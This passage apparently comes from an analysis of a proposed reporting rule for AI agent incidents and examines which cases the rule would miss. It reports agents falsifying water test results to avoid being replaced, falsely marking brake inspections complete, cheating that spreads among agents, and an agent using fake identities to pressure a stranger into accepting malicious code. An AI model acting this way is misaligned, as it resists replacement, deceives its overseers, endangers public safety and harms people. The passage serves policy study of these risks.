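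The rule would miss any failure that stays within one organisation, such as the agent that altered a water company's test results to avoid being replaced, or the one that falsely marked brake inspections as complete. Extending the signal to every falsified record would cover both, but Vaid's experiments suggest that such cheating spreads so easily among agents that the threshold might always be met. The rule could also miss the worst case from AISI's July test, in which an agent used fake identities to press a stranger into accepting malicious code, because the agent tried to persuade a person rather than break into a computer. In the Medicare case, no deadline in the rule would have started until OpenAI found the break-in, weeks after it happened.
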